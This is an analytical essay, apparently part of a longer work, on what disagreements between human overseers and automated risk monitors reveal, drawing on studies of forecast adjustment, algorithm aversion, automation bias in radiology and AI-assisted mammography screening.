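Large adjustments went in the right direction more often in every comparison, and the manufacturers' small upward ones did little better than chance. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so forecasters make one only with a good reason, such as a price cut that the software doesn't account for. Many small changes seemed to come from people who wanted to show they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tend to adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, and approve the rest unchanged once they are tired.

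The direction of a change mattered as much as its size. Downward changes cut the manufacturers' average error from 47% to 27%, while upward changes raised it from 29% to 40%. The median error after upward changes fell slightly, from 20% to 18%, so a few very bad changes caused most of the rise in the average. About a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, and another third were in the right direction but went too far.

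Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. Optimism leads sales forecasters to raise their forecasts, but it would lead someone who oversees risky cases to underestimate the risk. An engineer who wants her project finished may be too ready to dismiss a monitor's flag on it, whereas a nurse who raises a concern usually makes more work for herself. This suggests more caution when a person judges a case safer than the monitor does than when they judge it riskier, but that can't be tested with the sales data.

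The retailer's upward changes were the worst of all, and raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Much of this happened because the software estimated likely sales, but the forecasters often estimated how much stock would keep the shop from running out. A forecaster who changed 500 units to 550 for that reason wasn't disputing the software's estimate of demand. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, studied this habit in an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants were especially prone to forecast too high when the company had a demanding target for keeping goods in stock and was also running a promotion. An overseer could make a similar mistake by flagging cases based on how much harm they would do if they were bad, when the monitor's score only measures how likely they are to be bad.

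### Limits of the size rule

If small changes are mostly noise, a company should gain by banning them. Fildes and colleagues tested this on data they had held back, by cancelling the smaller half of the adjustments. They also tested the half-and-half rule, which halved every adjustment because these managers had already seen the software's forecast. The table shows the average percentage error under each approach.

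| Adjustments | Software alone | As managers made them | Without the smaller half | All halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 53% | 30% | 36% | 49% |
| Retailer, upward | 30% | 48% | 47% | 39% |
| Retailer, downward | 35% | 24% | 27% | 28% |

Cancelling small changes made the average error worse in three of the four groups and barely helped in the fourth. Most of the small downward changes had been in the right direction, and the very damaging upward changes were too large to be cancelled. Cancelling small changes did reduce the median error for upward changes, but the researchers concluded that it was unlikely to improve accuracy overall. Halving the adjustments, which is the same as averaging the original and adjusted forecasts, reduced the harm from upward changes but lost much of the benefit of downward ones, so averaging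 is a poor way to treat a disagreement in which the person usually has good information.

Later work supports the finding on direction more clearly than the one on size. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward adjustments usually improved it, particularly when they were large. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a 2013 study of a manufacturer whose managers had a real reason to adjust forecasts for promotions but often adjusted them far too much.

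The 2025 analysis also found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or predicted little, so a large change may not rest on a good reason. An organisation that escalates only wide gaps should check the results for each direction separately, because a single threshold may be too low for reassuring disagreements and too high for worried ones.

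### Combining people with language models

Recent studies use a language model in place of the sales software, and often a crowd in place of the manager. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) took 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a forecasting crowd or a statistical method, and added forecasts from four language models that hadn't seen the existing one. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a language-model system that searches the news, and compares it with market prices on two sets of questions. Both studies fitted the weights to past outcomes instead of using equal weights. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

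| Questions | Existing forecast | Language model | Combined | Change from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets, crowds and statistical methods | 0.0757 | 0.0946 | 0.0732 | 3.4% less error |
| Heavily traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 4.5% less error |
| Market questions from the ForecastBench test | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 5% more error |

In the first two rows, a clearly weaker model still improved the better forecast, though only by a few per cent. Tiwari and colleagues measured a gain of about the same size on a separate set of 1,173 later questions, but that was too few to rule out no gain. Their models were fairly old and couldn't search the web, so current ones may well add more.

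The models helped more when fewer people had taken part. Their combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, where one hurried person, rather than a crowd, judges each case. The gain roughly halved when a model saw the existing forecast before giving its own.

Combining forecasts can reduce accuracy when one forecaster is much weaker than the other. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and language models to rank 30 live fundraising projects by how much money they would raise. The best model's ranking correlated with the actual ranking at 0.74, and the best person's at 0.45. Averaging two such rankings beats the model's alone only if they correlate with each other at less than about 0.29. The experts' correlations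 with the top models ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.58, so averaging the best person's ranking with the best model's could have helped or hurt. With only 30 projects, even the difference between the best model and the best person could be due to chance.

All of this assumes that a formula combines the forecasts. People who combine them in their heads may do much worse, as the radiologists who saw an AI tool's predictions did. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot in which 42 people consulted a language model while forecasting live market questions. On a Brier scale multiplied by 100, people without a model scored 14.7 and the models alone averaged 5.5. The group averages imply that people with a model scored about 13.6, so they lost most of the benefit. Nine of them, who used the model mainly to check their existing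 guess, scored 31.7, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Another nine, who went back and forth with the model and questioned its reasoning, scored 3.8, close to the market's 3.5. Ming sorted people into these groups after watching how they worked, so the pilot can't show that adopting the second method would help.

Fitted weights also need a track record, which a company with a new monitor doesn't have. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when a person can be sure of gaining from a model if she knows only that its accuracy exceeds some minimum. In their basic setting, with normally distributed errors, giving the model a small positive weight is guaranteed to help if:

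γ < δ × share of the variance in her judgments that is noise

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between her errors and the model's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth. If their errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the condition holds automatically. If they share errors, the condition holds only if the model is accurate enough or the person noisy enough. On real forecasting questions, Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

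### Does a wide gap predict error?

Tiwari and colleagues also answer this mathematically. Start from the person's forecast h and move it some fraction λ of the way towards the model's forecast m. Plain averaging is λ = ½. If d = m − h is the disagreement and e = h − y is the person's error, then:

best λ = −(average of d × e) ÷ (average of d²)

reduction in squared error = (average of d × e)² ÷ (average of d²)

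The disagreement helps only if the model's forecasts tend to differ from the person's in the direction that corrects the person's errors. Suppose the person puts 100 events at 30% each and the model puts them all at 50%, a gap of 20 points every time. If 30 of the events happen, the best λ is 0 and the model adds nothing. If 40 happen, the best λ is 0.5, a plain average, which lowers the Brier score by 0.01. If 50 happen, the best λ is 1, which means adopting the model's forecast and lowers the score by 0.04.

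The meaning of a wide gap depends on how confident the other party was. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten language models forecast 150 prediction-market questions at five points in each market's life, without showing them the market price. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate of the ten, differed from the market by more than 20 percentage points in 303 of its 750 forecasts. It beat the market in 80.9% of these disagreements when the price was between 40% and 60%, but in only 19.8% when the price was below 10% or above 90%.

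The model was usually wrong to disagree, so that second figure is a reason to ignore it when choosing a single forecast. But the model's disagreement still picked out questions where surprises were unusually common. If the price is 5%, a model that differs by more than 20 points must be higher, and it can be more accurate than the price only if the unlikely event happens. If the prices were accurate and the disagreements meant nothing, that would occur in fewer than 10% of these cases. It occurred in about 16 of 81, or roughly twice that maximum.

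A monitor that confidently clears a case is like the market when its price is extreme. An overseer who objects will usually be wrong, but her objection may still justify a review. The evidence is thin because the 81 cases include repeated forecasts of the same questions, and because the market's extreme prices may have been inaccurate even when the model agreed with them.

### When to average and when to escalate

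Averaging two existing judgments settles a conflict at no extra cost, but it adds no evidence. Escalation means paying someone to find out more. *AIA Forecaster* compares the two approaches directly, though the disagreements are among ten runs of one system rather than between a person and a machine. A simple average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. A supervising model that read the ten forecasts and reasoned to a new one did worse, at 0.1168. Another supervisor identified the disagreements among the forecasts, ran new searches to resolve them, and replaced the average only when its confidence was high. It scored 0.1125.

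The new searches therefore improved on averaging by about 1%, while another opinion on the same material made the forecasts worse. Part of the difference may come from the confidence rule, which only the searching supervisor had. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer should be able to open a file or question someone, not just reread what the overseer and monitor have already seen.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the organisation would otherwise do. In the earlier example, a review adds 2 units of loss, catches 80% of bad cases and avoids 200 units of harm per catch. Suppose also that the organisation can stop a case immediately, which adds 20 units of loss if the case was good, and that reviewers never stop a good case. The table gives the expected loss from each choice, assuming the average is the right probability.

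| The two estimates | Average | Let it continue | Stop it now | Review it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% and 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8 | 19.9 | 2.2 |
| 2% and 10% | 6% | 12 | 18.8 | 4.4 |
| 30% and 90% | 60% | 120 | 8 | 26 |

Only the middle case should be reviewed, even though its gap is 8 points and the last case has a gap of 60. With these costs, review is the best choice when the probability is between 1.25% and 30%. Below that range the case can continue, and above it stopping at once is better than waiting for an imperfect review. A wide gap is still a sign that the average may be wrong, especially if the organisation has no record of who tends to be right.

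Averaging suits frequent decisions that allow a compromise, such as how many coats to order, because errors in both directions partly cancel out over the year. It also makes sense when no reviewer could learn more before the decision is due. It works badly when one party may know a decisive fact. If a formula gives the professor with the broken leg a 95% chance of going to the cinema and his neighbour gives him 1%, the average is 48%, but a phone call would show which forecast is right.

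## Is the disagreement real, or a reaction to the machine?

The neighbour doubted the formula because he knew about the broken leg. If he had instead doubted it because it was wrong last week, his 1% would be no evidence about the professor's plans. An overseer who sees the monitor's score before giving her verdict has the same problem. She may flag a case she would otherwise have passed because she distrusts the score, which creates a false mismatch, or drop a suspicion because the score is reassuring, which removes a real mismatch.

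The earlier example shows how much damage distrust and excessive trust can each do. Suppose the monitor has just made a well-known mistake, and the overseer reacts by flagging 5% of the cases that she and the monitor would both have cleared, regardless of their content. Or suppose she trusts the monitor too much and adopts its verdict in half the cases where she would have disagreed.

| | Human-only flags | Bad cases among them | Share of jointly flagged cases that are bad |
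|---|---|---|---|
| She judges independently | 952.5 | 12 (1.3%) | 49% |
| She distrusts the monitor | 1,376 | 12.4 (0.9%) | 49% |
| She defers to the monitor | 476 | 6 (1.3%) | 19% |

Distrust lowers the share of bad cases among the human-only flags below the 1.25% cut-off, so the 12 well-founded flags are no longer worth searching for. Deference is harder to notice because it leaves that share unchanged. But the reviewer now misses half of the bad cases that only she had caught, and her agreement with the monitor is much weaker evidence than before.

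### Losing trust after a mistake

People quickly lose confidence in an algorithm when they see it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with almost 2,400 people. In three of them, participants predicted how well real business students had done, and in the other two they ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Their errors were larger than those of a statistical model with the same information, by 15–29% for the students and 90–97% for the states.

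Four of the studies randomly assigned people to see how a person's practice forecasts turned out, how the model's turned out, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. In all four studies, people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one study that difference could be due to chance.

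In the first study, people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5, compared with 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, didn't significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Disappointment may partly explain the lower confidence in the model. In the largest study, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6 right.

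These results are a reason to expect false mismatches, but they don't show how common such mismatches are. People made one choice that covered all their paid forecasts, so the studies didn't measure whether distrust changed their view of a particular case. An overseer who ignores the monitor relies on her own judgment, which is what a mismatch trigger requires. Her distrust does harm only if it makes her flag cases she would otherwise have passed.

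A little control makes people more willing to use an imperfect model. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people predicted students' maths results and could choose to use a model they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts and 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a second study, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, 68% when they could adjust them by 2 percentiles and 71% when they could adjust them by 10, so the amount of control hardly mattered.

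Being able to send a case for review also gives overseers limited control, so a mismatch trigger might make them resent the monitor less. This is a guess, because these experiments were about adjusting forecasts and had no reviewers.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments point the opposite way. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them some advice, and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both were true, because the algorithm was just an average. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

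weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labeled as coming from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 with the algorithm label, but only to 149 with the other label.

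Logg and colleagues saw the same preference when people predicted song rankings and romantic attraction. It weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among national security professionals, who relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Both conditions apply to an experienced overseer comparing a monitor with her own judgment, so she may well trust the monitor less than the people with the photograph trusted the algorithm.

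The two sets of experiments are mostly consistent. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the control groups of the 2015 studies, who hadn't seen the model make mistakes, chose it more often than they chose a person. Nobody in the photograph experiment had seen the algorithm make a mistake either.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise. MIT Sloan gives forecasting sales and estimating a painting's age as examples of tasks for which people tend to prefer AI. A monitor that scans computer logs probably meets both conditions, but a nurse may feel that an early warning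 score fails the second because assessing a patient requires attention to the individual.

Two other meta-analyses suggest caution in applying any such average broadly. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) estimate an overall aversion of 0.21 standard deviations among consumers, but conclude that it depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes an analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but showed no clear preference when only evaluating it. An overseer has to act, which makes aversion more likely. But if perceived capability matters this much, people should be less averse to better monitors, and erased mismatches would then become the bigger risk.

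### Deferring to the score

Automation bias can erase a mismatch in either direction. An overseer may withdraw a suspicion because the monitor cleared the case, or agree with a flag she would otherwise have rejected. She may also look less carefully once she has seen the score, because the question already seems answered. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises research in which people blended their own judgment with an algorithm's and relied too much on the algorithm when their own insight was more valuable. A mismatch trigger would therefore miss the cases where it is most useful.

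When bad cases are rare, overseers can easily learn to defer to a monitor. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports that people with experience of two options favoured the one that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. If 1% of cases are bad, a monitor that cleared everything would be right 99% of the time, and an overseer could work with it for weeks without seeing a reason to doubt it.

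The largest record of people coming to agree with a monitor is from hospitals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists at a large American health system before and after it introduced an AI tool. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area marked. Once the tool was in use, it disagreed with the radiologist on 3.3% of scans. In about half of these, only the tool reported a clot, and in the rest, only the radiologist did.

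In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2–3% of the scans that the tool had cleared.

The fall may have happened because radiologists learned from experience which of the tool's findings to trust, or because they slipped into automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because their main comparison is between the tool and the radiologists' reports, with no independent record of who had a clot. They add that hospitals may also have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

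To see what such a record would add, suppose that 88 of every 100 positive findings are real clots and 12 are false alarms.

| | False alarms rejected | Real clots rejected | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 of 12 | 20 of 88 | 33% |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 10 of 12 | 2 of 88 | 83% |
| Second year, if they deferred | 4 of 12 | 8 of 88 | 33% |

Both second-year outcomes have 12 rejections, so the rejection rate can't distinguish them. A panel of experts would need to reread a random sample of the flagged scans from each year, without seeing the tool's output or the original report. The sample must include findings that the radiologists accepted, because those would include any false alarms they accepted out of deference. Rereading only the rejected findings could be misleading. If deferring radiologists gave up their weakest objections first,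 the share of justified rejections would rise even as more false alarms got through.

In this example, deferring to the tool reduces the radiologists' total errors from 22 to 16, because the tool is usually right, and a hospital might reasonably welcome that. But it also eliminates six of the ten correct objections, and correct objections are what a mismatch trigger is meant to find.

Follow-up scans are weak evidence of who was right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected the tool's finding. On that scan, the radiologist and the tool both reported a clot in 31% of these patients and no clot in 65%. The percentages imply only about 26 patients, and clots can form or dissolve within a month.

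The same rate of disagreement can also come from different habits. The researchers recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image in the tool's alert. The quarter who did this least did so for 8% of alerts and rejected 19% of positive findings. The quarter who did it most did so for 45% of alerts and also rejected 19%. A group in between, at 26%, rejected only 9%. The least active group may have been ignoring the tool, while the most active may have been checking its evidence and finding faults. An organisation that logs whether the overseer opened the monitor's evidence would have a better idea of what her disagreement means.

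### An experiment in which the score hardly mattered

People don't always follow a score they can see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a selective American university that showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The researchers trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, so for those applicants the officers saw the higher or lower score at random.

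Seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The confidence interval rules out an effect of much more than one point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so a one-point effect would be a relative increase of roughly a quarter.

The influence also didn't grow with the gap between the two scores, as a strong influence should. The paper's breakdown by size of gap has the wrong sign in half its rows, but correcting the signs doesn't produce a steady pattern. The higher score raised admissions by about 2.4 points when the gap was three and lowered them by about 4.3 points when the gap was five.

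Lee and colleagues suggest that the officers may have given the score little weight, or used it but disregarded modest differences. The average could also be near zero because some officers deferred to the score and others reacted against it. The setting probably matters too. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters. The lung-clot tool, by contrast, gives a definite finding and marks it on the image.

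The result is reassuring about one kind of influence, but it doesn't show that the officers would have caught a bad score. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. An organisation with two automated monitors of similar accuracy could still copy the admissions design to measure how much its overseers' verdicts depend on the score they see.

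### Recording the judgment first

The simplest protection is to collect the overseer's verdict before she sees the score. The software locks her verdict, records the time, and then shows her the score. She can still change her mind, but the software stores the revised verdict separately. The locked verdict determines whether there is a mismatch, and the difference between her two verdicts shows how much the score influenced her. *Advice taking in medical decision making* explains that studies of advice also typically collect people's estimates before and after they receive it.

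Seeing a score can strongly affect a person's first judgment. In the maths-forecasting experiment, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own differed from it by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. Showing the model's forecast first therefore removed more than half of the usual disagreement, and nobody could have detected this from a log of the final answers.

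But Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the forecast also made people more accurate, and that no one who saw it had an average error above 28 percentiles. Showing the score afterwards may recover only part of this benefit, because people tend to stick to their first judgment. Logg and colleagues found that people typically move only 30–35% of the way towards advice. At that rate, someone who began 18.7 percentiles from the model would finish 12 or 13 away, compared with 8.2 for someone who saw the forecast first. This comparison is rough because it combines different experiments.

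The organisation can make up for some of this by combining the two recorded judgments with a formula. This works better when the judgments are independent, as the language-model forecasts in the previous section showed.

Recording a first verdict also takes time. At ten seconds a case, 10,000 cases would take almost 28 hours. An organisation that can't spare the time could record first verdicts for a random sample. This is enough to measure deference, but the trigger would then have independent verdicts only for the sampled cases. Overseers in a hurry may click any answer to reveal the score, so the software should log how long they looked at the case.

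Hiding an urgent warning could be dangerous if it delayed treatment. The lung-clot tool, for instance, moves scans with suspected clots to the top of the queue. A hospital could keep that ordering and hide only the alert, but radiologists might guess the result from a scan's position. However, the typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived in 99.7% of cases. The software could have prompted the radiologist for a first impression then, with little delay.

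Even a locked verdict isn't completely independent of the monitor. An overseer who expects the monitor to catch everything may examine cases less carefully, and one who no longer trusts it may flag more of them. Both habits can affect her verdict even when she hasn't seen the monitor's score for that case, so an organisation has to look for them across many cases.

### Checking the logs

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies and argues that most research contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. Green wants government agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An organisation with a mismatch trigger can gather some of this evidence from its own logs.

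An organisation can check whether mismatches jump after a publicised machine error. If the monitor missed an attack hidden in an image, overseers have good reason to be more suspicious of images. But if they also start flagging ordinary text files that the monitor has cleared, they are probably reacting to the news, much as the weaker bail judges became harsher towards unrelated defendants after a frightening case. The organisation should also check whether the monitor's threshold or the mix of cases changed in the same week.

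In the earlier example, distrust raised the number of human-only flags from about 950 to almost 1,380. That increase would be easy to see, but it would be much harder to show that the extra flags were worthless. If they were as well founded as the overseer's usual flags, the total would include about 17 bad cases instead of 12, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a single batch.

The organisation can also use the logs to check whether mismatches are concentrated among a few overseers. In the first year of the lung-clot tool, the typical radiologist rejected about 20% of its positive findings, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about 65%. If overseers receive similar cases, such a wide spread suggests that many disagreements depend on who is judging. But small caseloads exaggerate the spread. The quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read a median of seven, which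 would include fewer than one positive finding on average. A radiologist who received one finding and rejected it would have a rejection rate of 100%. The organisation should compare the observed spread with what chance alone would produce from the same caseloads.

A cluster of mismatches among a few overseers doesn't prove that they are wrong, since they may notice more than the others. To test whether their mismatches predict confirmed problems, reviewers need to examine a mix of mismatches and randomly chosen cases on which the overseer and the monitor agreed, without being told which is which. In the original example, they would confirm about ten bad cases per 1,000 cases flagged only by the overseer, and about one per 1,000 cases flagged by neither. If the two rates were similar, the overseers' lone flags wouldn't help identify bad cases.

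If the organisation records the overseer's verdict both before and after she sees the monitor's score, reviewers can compare a sample of the flags she withdrew after seeing a low score with the flags she kept. If the withdrawn flags turn out to be real problems as often as the ones she kept, she is dropping sound suspicions because of the score, and the organisation should escalate on her first verdict.

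## What happens when a mismatch triggers a second look?

Several hospitals and screening programmes already compare doctors' readings of scans with an AI tool's and review the cases where the two disagree. Their records show how often this second look finds a real problem. They also show that reviewers sometimes dismiss correct warnings, in which case escalating the scan achieves nothing.

### Alerts after a first reading

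The largest record comes from PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German breast screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). As in the German study described earlier, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either flagged a woman, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her.

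Radiologists could choose a viewer with an AI tool from the Berlin company Vara. The tool tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the worklist. The radiologist first read the most suspicious 1.5% unaided. If the radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert marked the worrying area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Each alert was therefore a monitor-only flag, at least relative to that radiologist.

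At least one radiologist used this viewer for 260,739 women. An alert appeared for 2,233 of them, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 9% of the alerts shown therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, about 14 times the 0.64% detection rate in the whole AI group.

The true share could be higher than 9%, because radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts and nobody yet knew how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up. They also say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may overstate the tool's benefit, because a second radiologist read every mammogram and may have flagged some of these cases anyway. Also, 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and may never cause harm.

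A yield of 9% is far above the 1.2% that Lehnen and colleagues reported for cases flagged only by their AI tool. The tools had very different thresholds. Lehnen's tool flagged 8% of all examinations, while the Vara alert flagged 1.5%. The studies also defined monitor-only flags differently, since Lehnen's required two radiologists to have passed the case and PRAIM required only one.

A mediocre monitor can be useful if its threshold is strict. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an earlier version of the approach on past mammograms. When the AI decided every case, it was less accurate than the average radiologist, catching 84.6% of cancers compared with 87.2% at two sites whose images weren't used in its training. When it decided only the cases it was confident about and left the rest to the radiologist,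 the simulated pair caught 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the radiologist alone and raised fewer false alarms. The test included only cancers that screening had originally found, so it couldn't show whether the AI would catch those that both radiologists had missed.

PRAIM has weaknesses as a test of the tool. Some of its authors worked for Vara, and radiologists decided case by case whether to use the AI viewer. Some read the examinations tagged normal in that viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because their usual software could enlarge all four images at once. The women read without AI were therefore more likely to have cancer. After adjusting for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimate detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at similar recall rates. The adjustment seems careful, but unlike random assignment, it can't rule out every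 difference between the groups. Because of the switching, the 2,233 alerts also come disproportionately from radiologists who were willing to read difficult images with the tool.

### When only the radiologist is suspicious

The same study covers the opposite mismatch. The tool tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal, but radiologists sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference. The conferences recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is one cancer for every 400 discussions and 95 recalls. By comparison, the alerts led to 11 second looks and fewer than three recalls for each cancer found.

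Among the women the tool tagged normal, screening found cancer in 0.25% of those the radiologists flagged, 19 times the 0.013% rate for everyone tagged normal. The rate for the whole AI group was higher, at 0.64%, but that is the wrong comparison for a radiologist's lone suspicion, because the tool had already separated most of the women with cancer from those it tagged normal.

Even that comparison overstates the radiologists' skill. Screening could detect a cancer in this group only if a radiologist flagged the case, so all 20 detected cancers had to be among the flagged cases. The factor of 19 is 154,891 ÷ 8,032, and it would have been the same if the radiologists had flagged cases at random. Their skill depends on how many cancers were in the cases they didn't flag. If their flags were no better than chance, 386 of the women tagged normal (0.25%) would have had cancer, and 366 of those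 cancers would still have been undetected.

A rough calculation suggests there were fewer. Lehnen and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70% for German screening, which would imply some 720 undetected cancers in the whole AI group. Many of these would not have been visible at the time. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a Swiss study of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, reports that radiologists who re-examined the old images saw no abnormality in 69% of cases. At that rate, perhaps 220 of the 720 would have been visible, including some in women whom the tool had not tagged normal. The radiologists' flags were therefore probably informative, but by much less than a factor of 19.

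The "normal" tag may also have kept radiologists from flagging some cancers. Among women whose mammograms were read without the AI viewer, the tool would have tagged 107,164 as normal, and screening found 25 cancers among them, or 23 per 100,000. The rate among women tagged normal in the AI group was 13 per 100,000. Radiologists using the viewer could see the tag before they looked at the images, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce needless recalls through automation bias. But with only 45 cancers across both groups, the difference is barely larger than chance would produce, and the radiologists' choice of viewer may explain part of it. The alert avoided this problem because it appeared after the first reading.

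Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged normal, which would have eliminated this kind of mismatch. Recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, rather than 2.5% lower. The gain in cancer detection would have shrunk slightly, from 17.6% to 16.7%. Given these figures, a programme could reasonably decide that the few extra cancers found when only the radiologist flags an examination don't justify the extra recalls.

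The numbers don't reflect how harmful each cancer is, but the escalation rule depends on the harm avoided. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the two kinds of mismatch had the same cancer rate but involved different types of cancer. Nine of the ten cancers that only the tool flagged were invasive, and all nine were of a relatively slow-growing type. The 13 that only the radiologists flagged included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, found a similar pattern. Of 40 cancers that two human readers detected but one reader plus an AI tool missed, 35 were high-risk. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to record how serious each confirmed case was before dropping the kind of mismatch that looks like the weaker trigger.

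### Warnings that nobody opened

One American health system reviewed far fewer mismatches and confirmed more than half of them. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes 111,674 urgent CT scans, which radiologists read alongside an AI tool that checked for bleeding in the skull, broken neck bones and blood clots in the lungs. Software searched the radiologists' reports and flagged cases where the report was negative, the tool rated a problem highly probable, and the radiologist had never opened the tool's output. It then emailed a quality team, which had the scan checked again.

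The tool prioritised 12,412 scans as positive, and only 46 of them met all three conditions. The second look confirmed missed diagnoses in 26 of the 46 (57%). In 85% of these cases, staff corrected the report and documented that they had communicated the finding within 24 hours of the original signature. The scheme required about three reviews every two months.

The third condition probably explains much of the yield. A radiologist who opens the tool's finding and rejects it has considered the question, while one who never opens it may have overlooked a small bleed. The scheme covered only the second kind of mismatch. A hospital that reviewed every disagreement would have many more cases and probably a lower yield, so the 57% doesn't show how often the tool was right when a radiologist deliberately rejected its finding. The figure is also imprecise, because with 46 cases the 95% confidence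 interval runs from about 42% to 70%.

An organisation that already logs whether overseers open the monitor's evidence can copy this with little extra work, but the scheme only helps when the monitor flags something and the overseer doesn't. If the overseer is worried but the monitor has flagged nothing, there is no unread warning to find.

### How the cases reach the reviewer

A high confirmation rate can also result from how researchers choose the cases and what they show the reviewers. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that checks blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight readings from patients at home. The agent looks up the patient's records and rates each reading as not an issue, monitor, urgent or emergency. Three clinicians rated each of 500 readings without seeing the agent's rating, and at least two of them agreed on 467.

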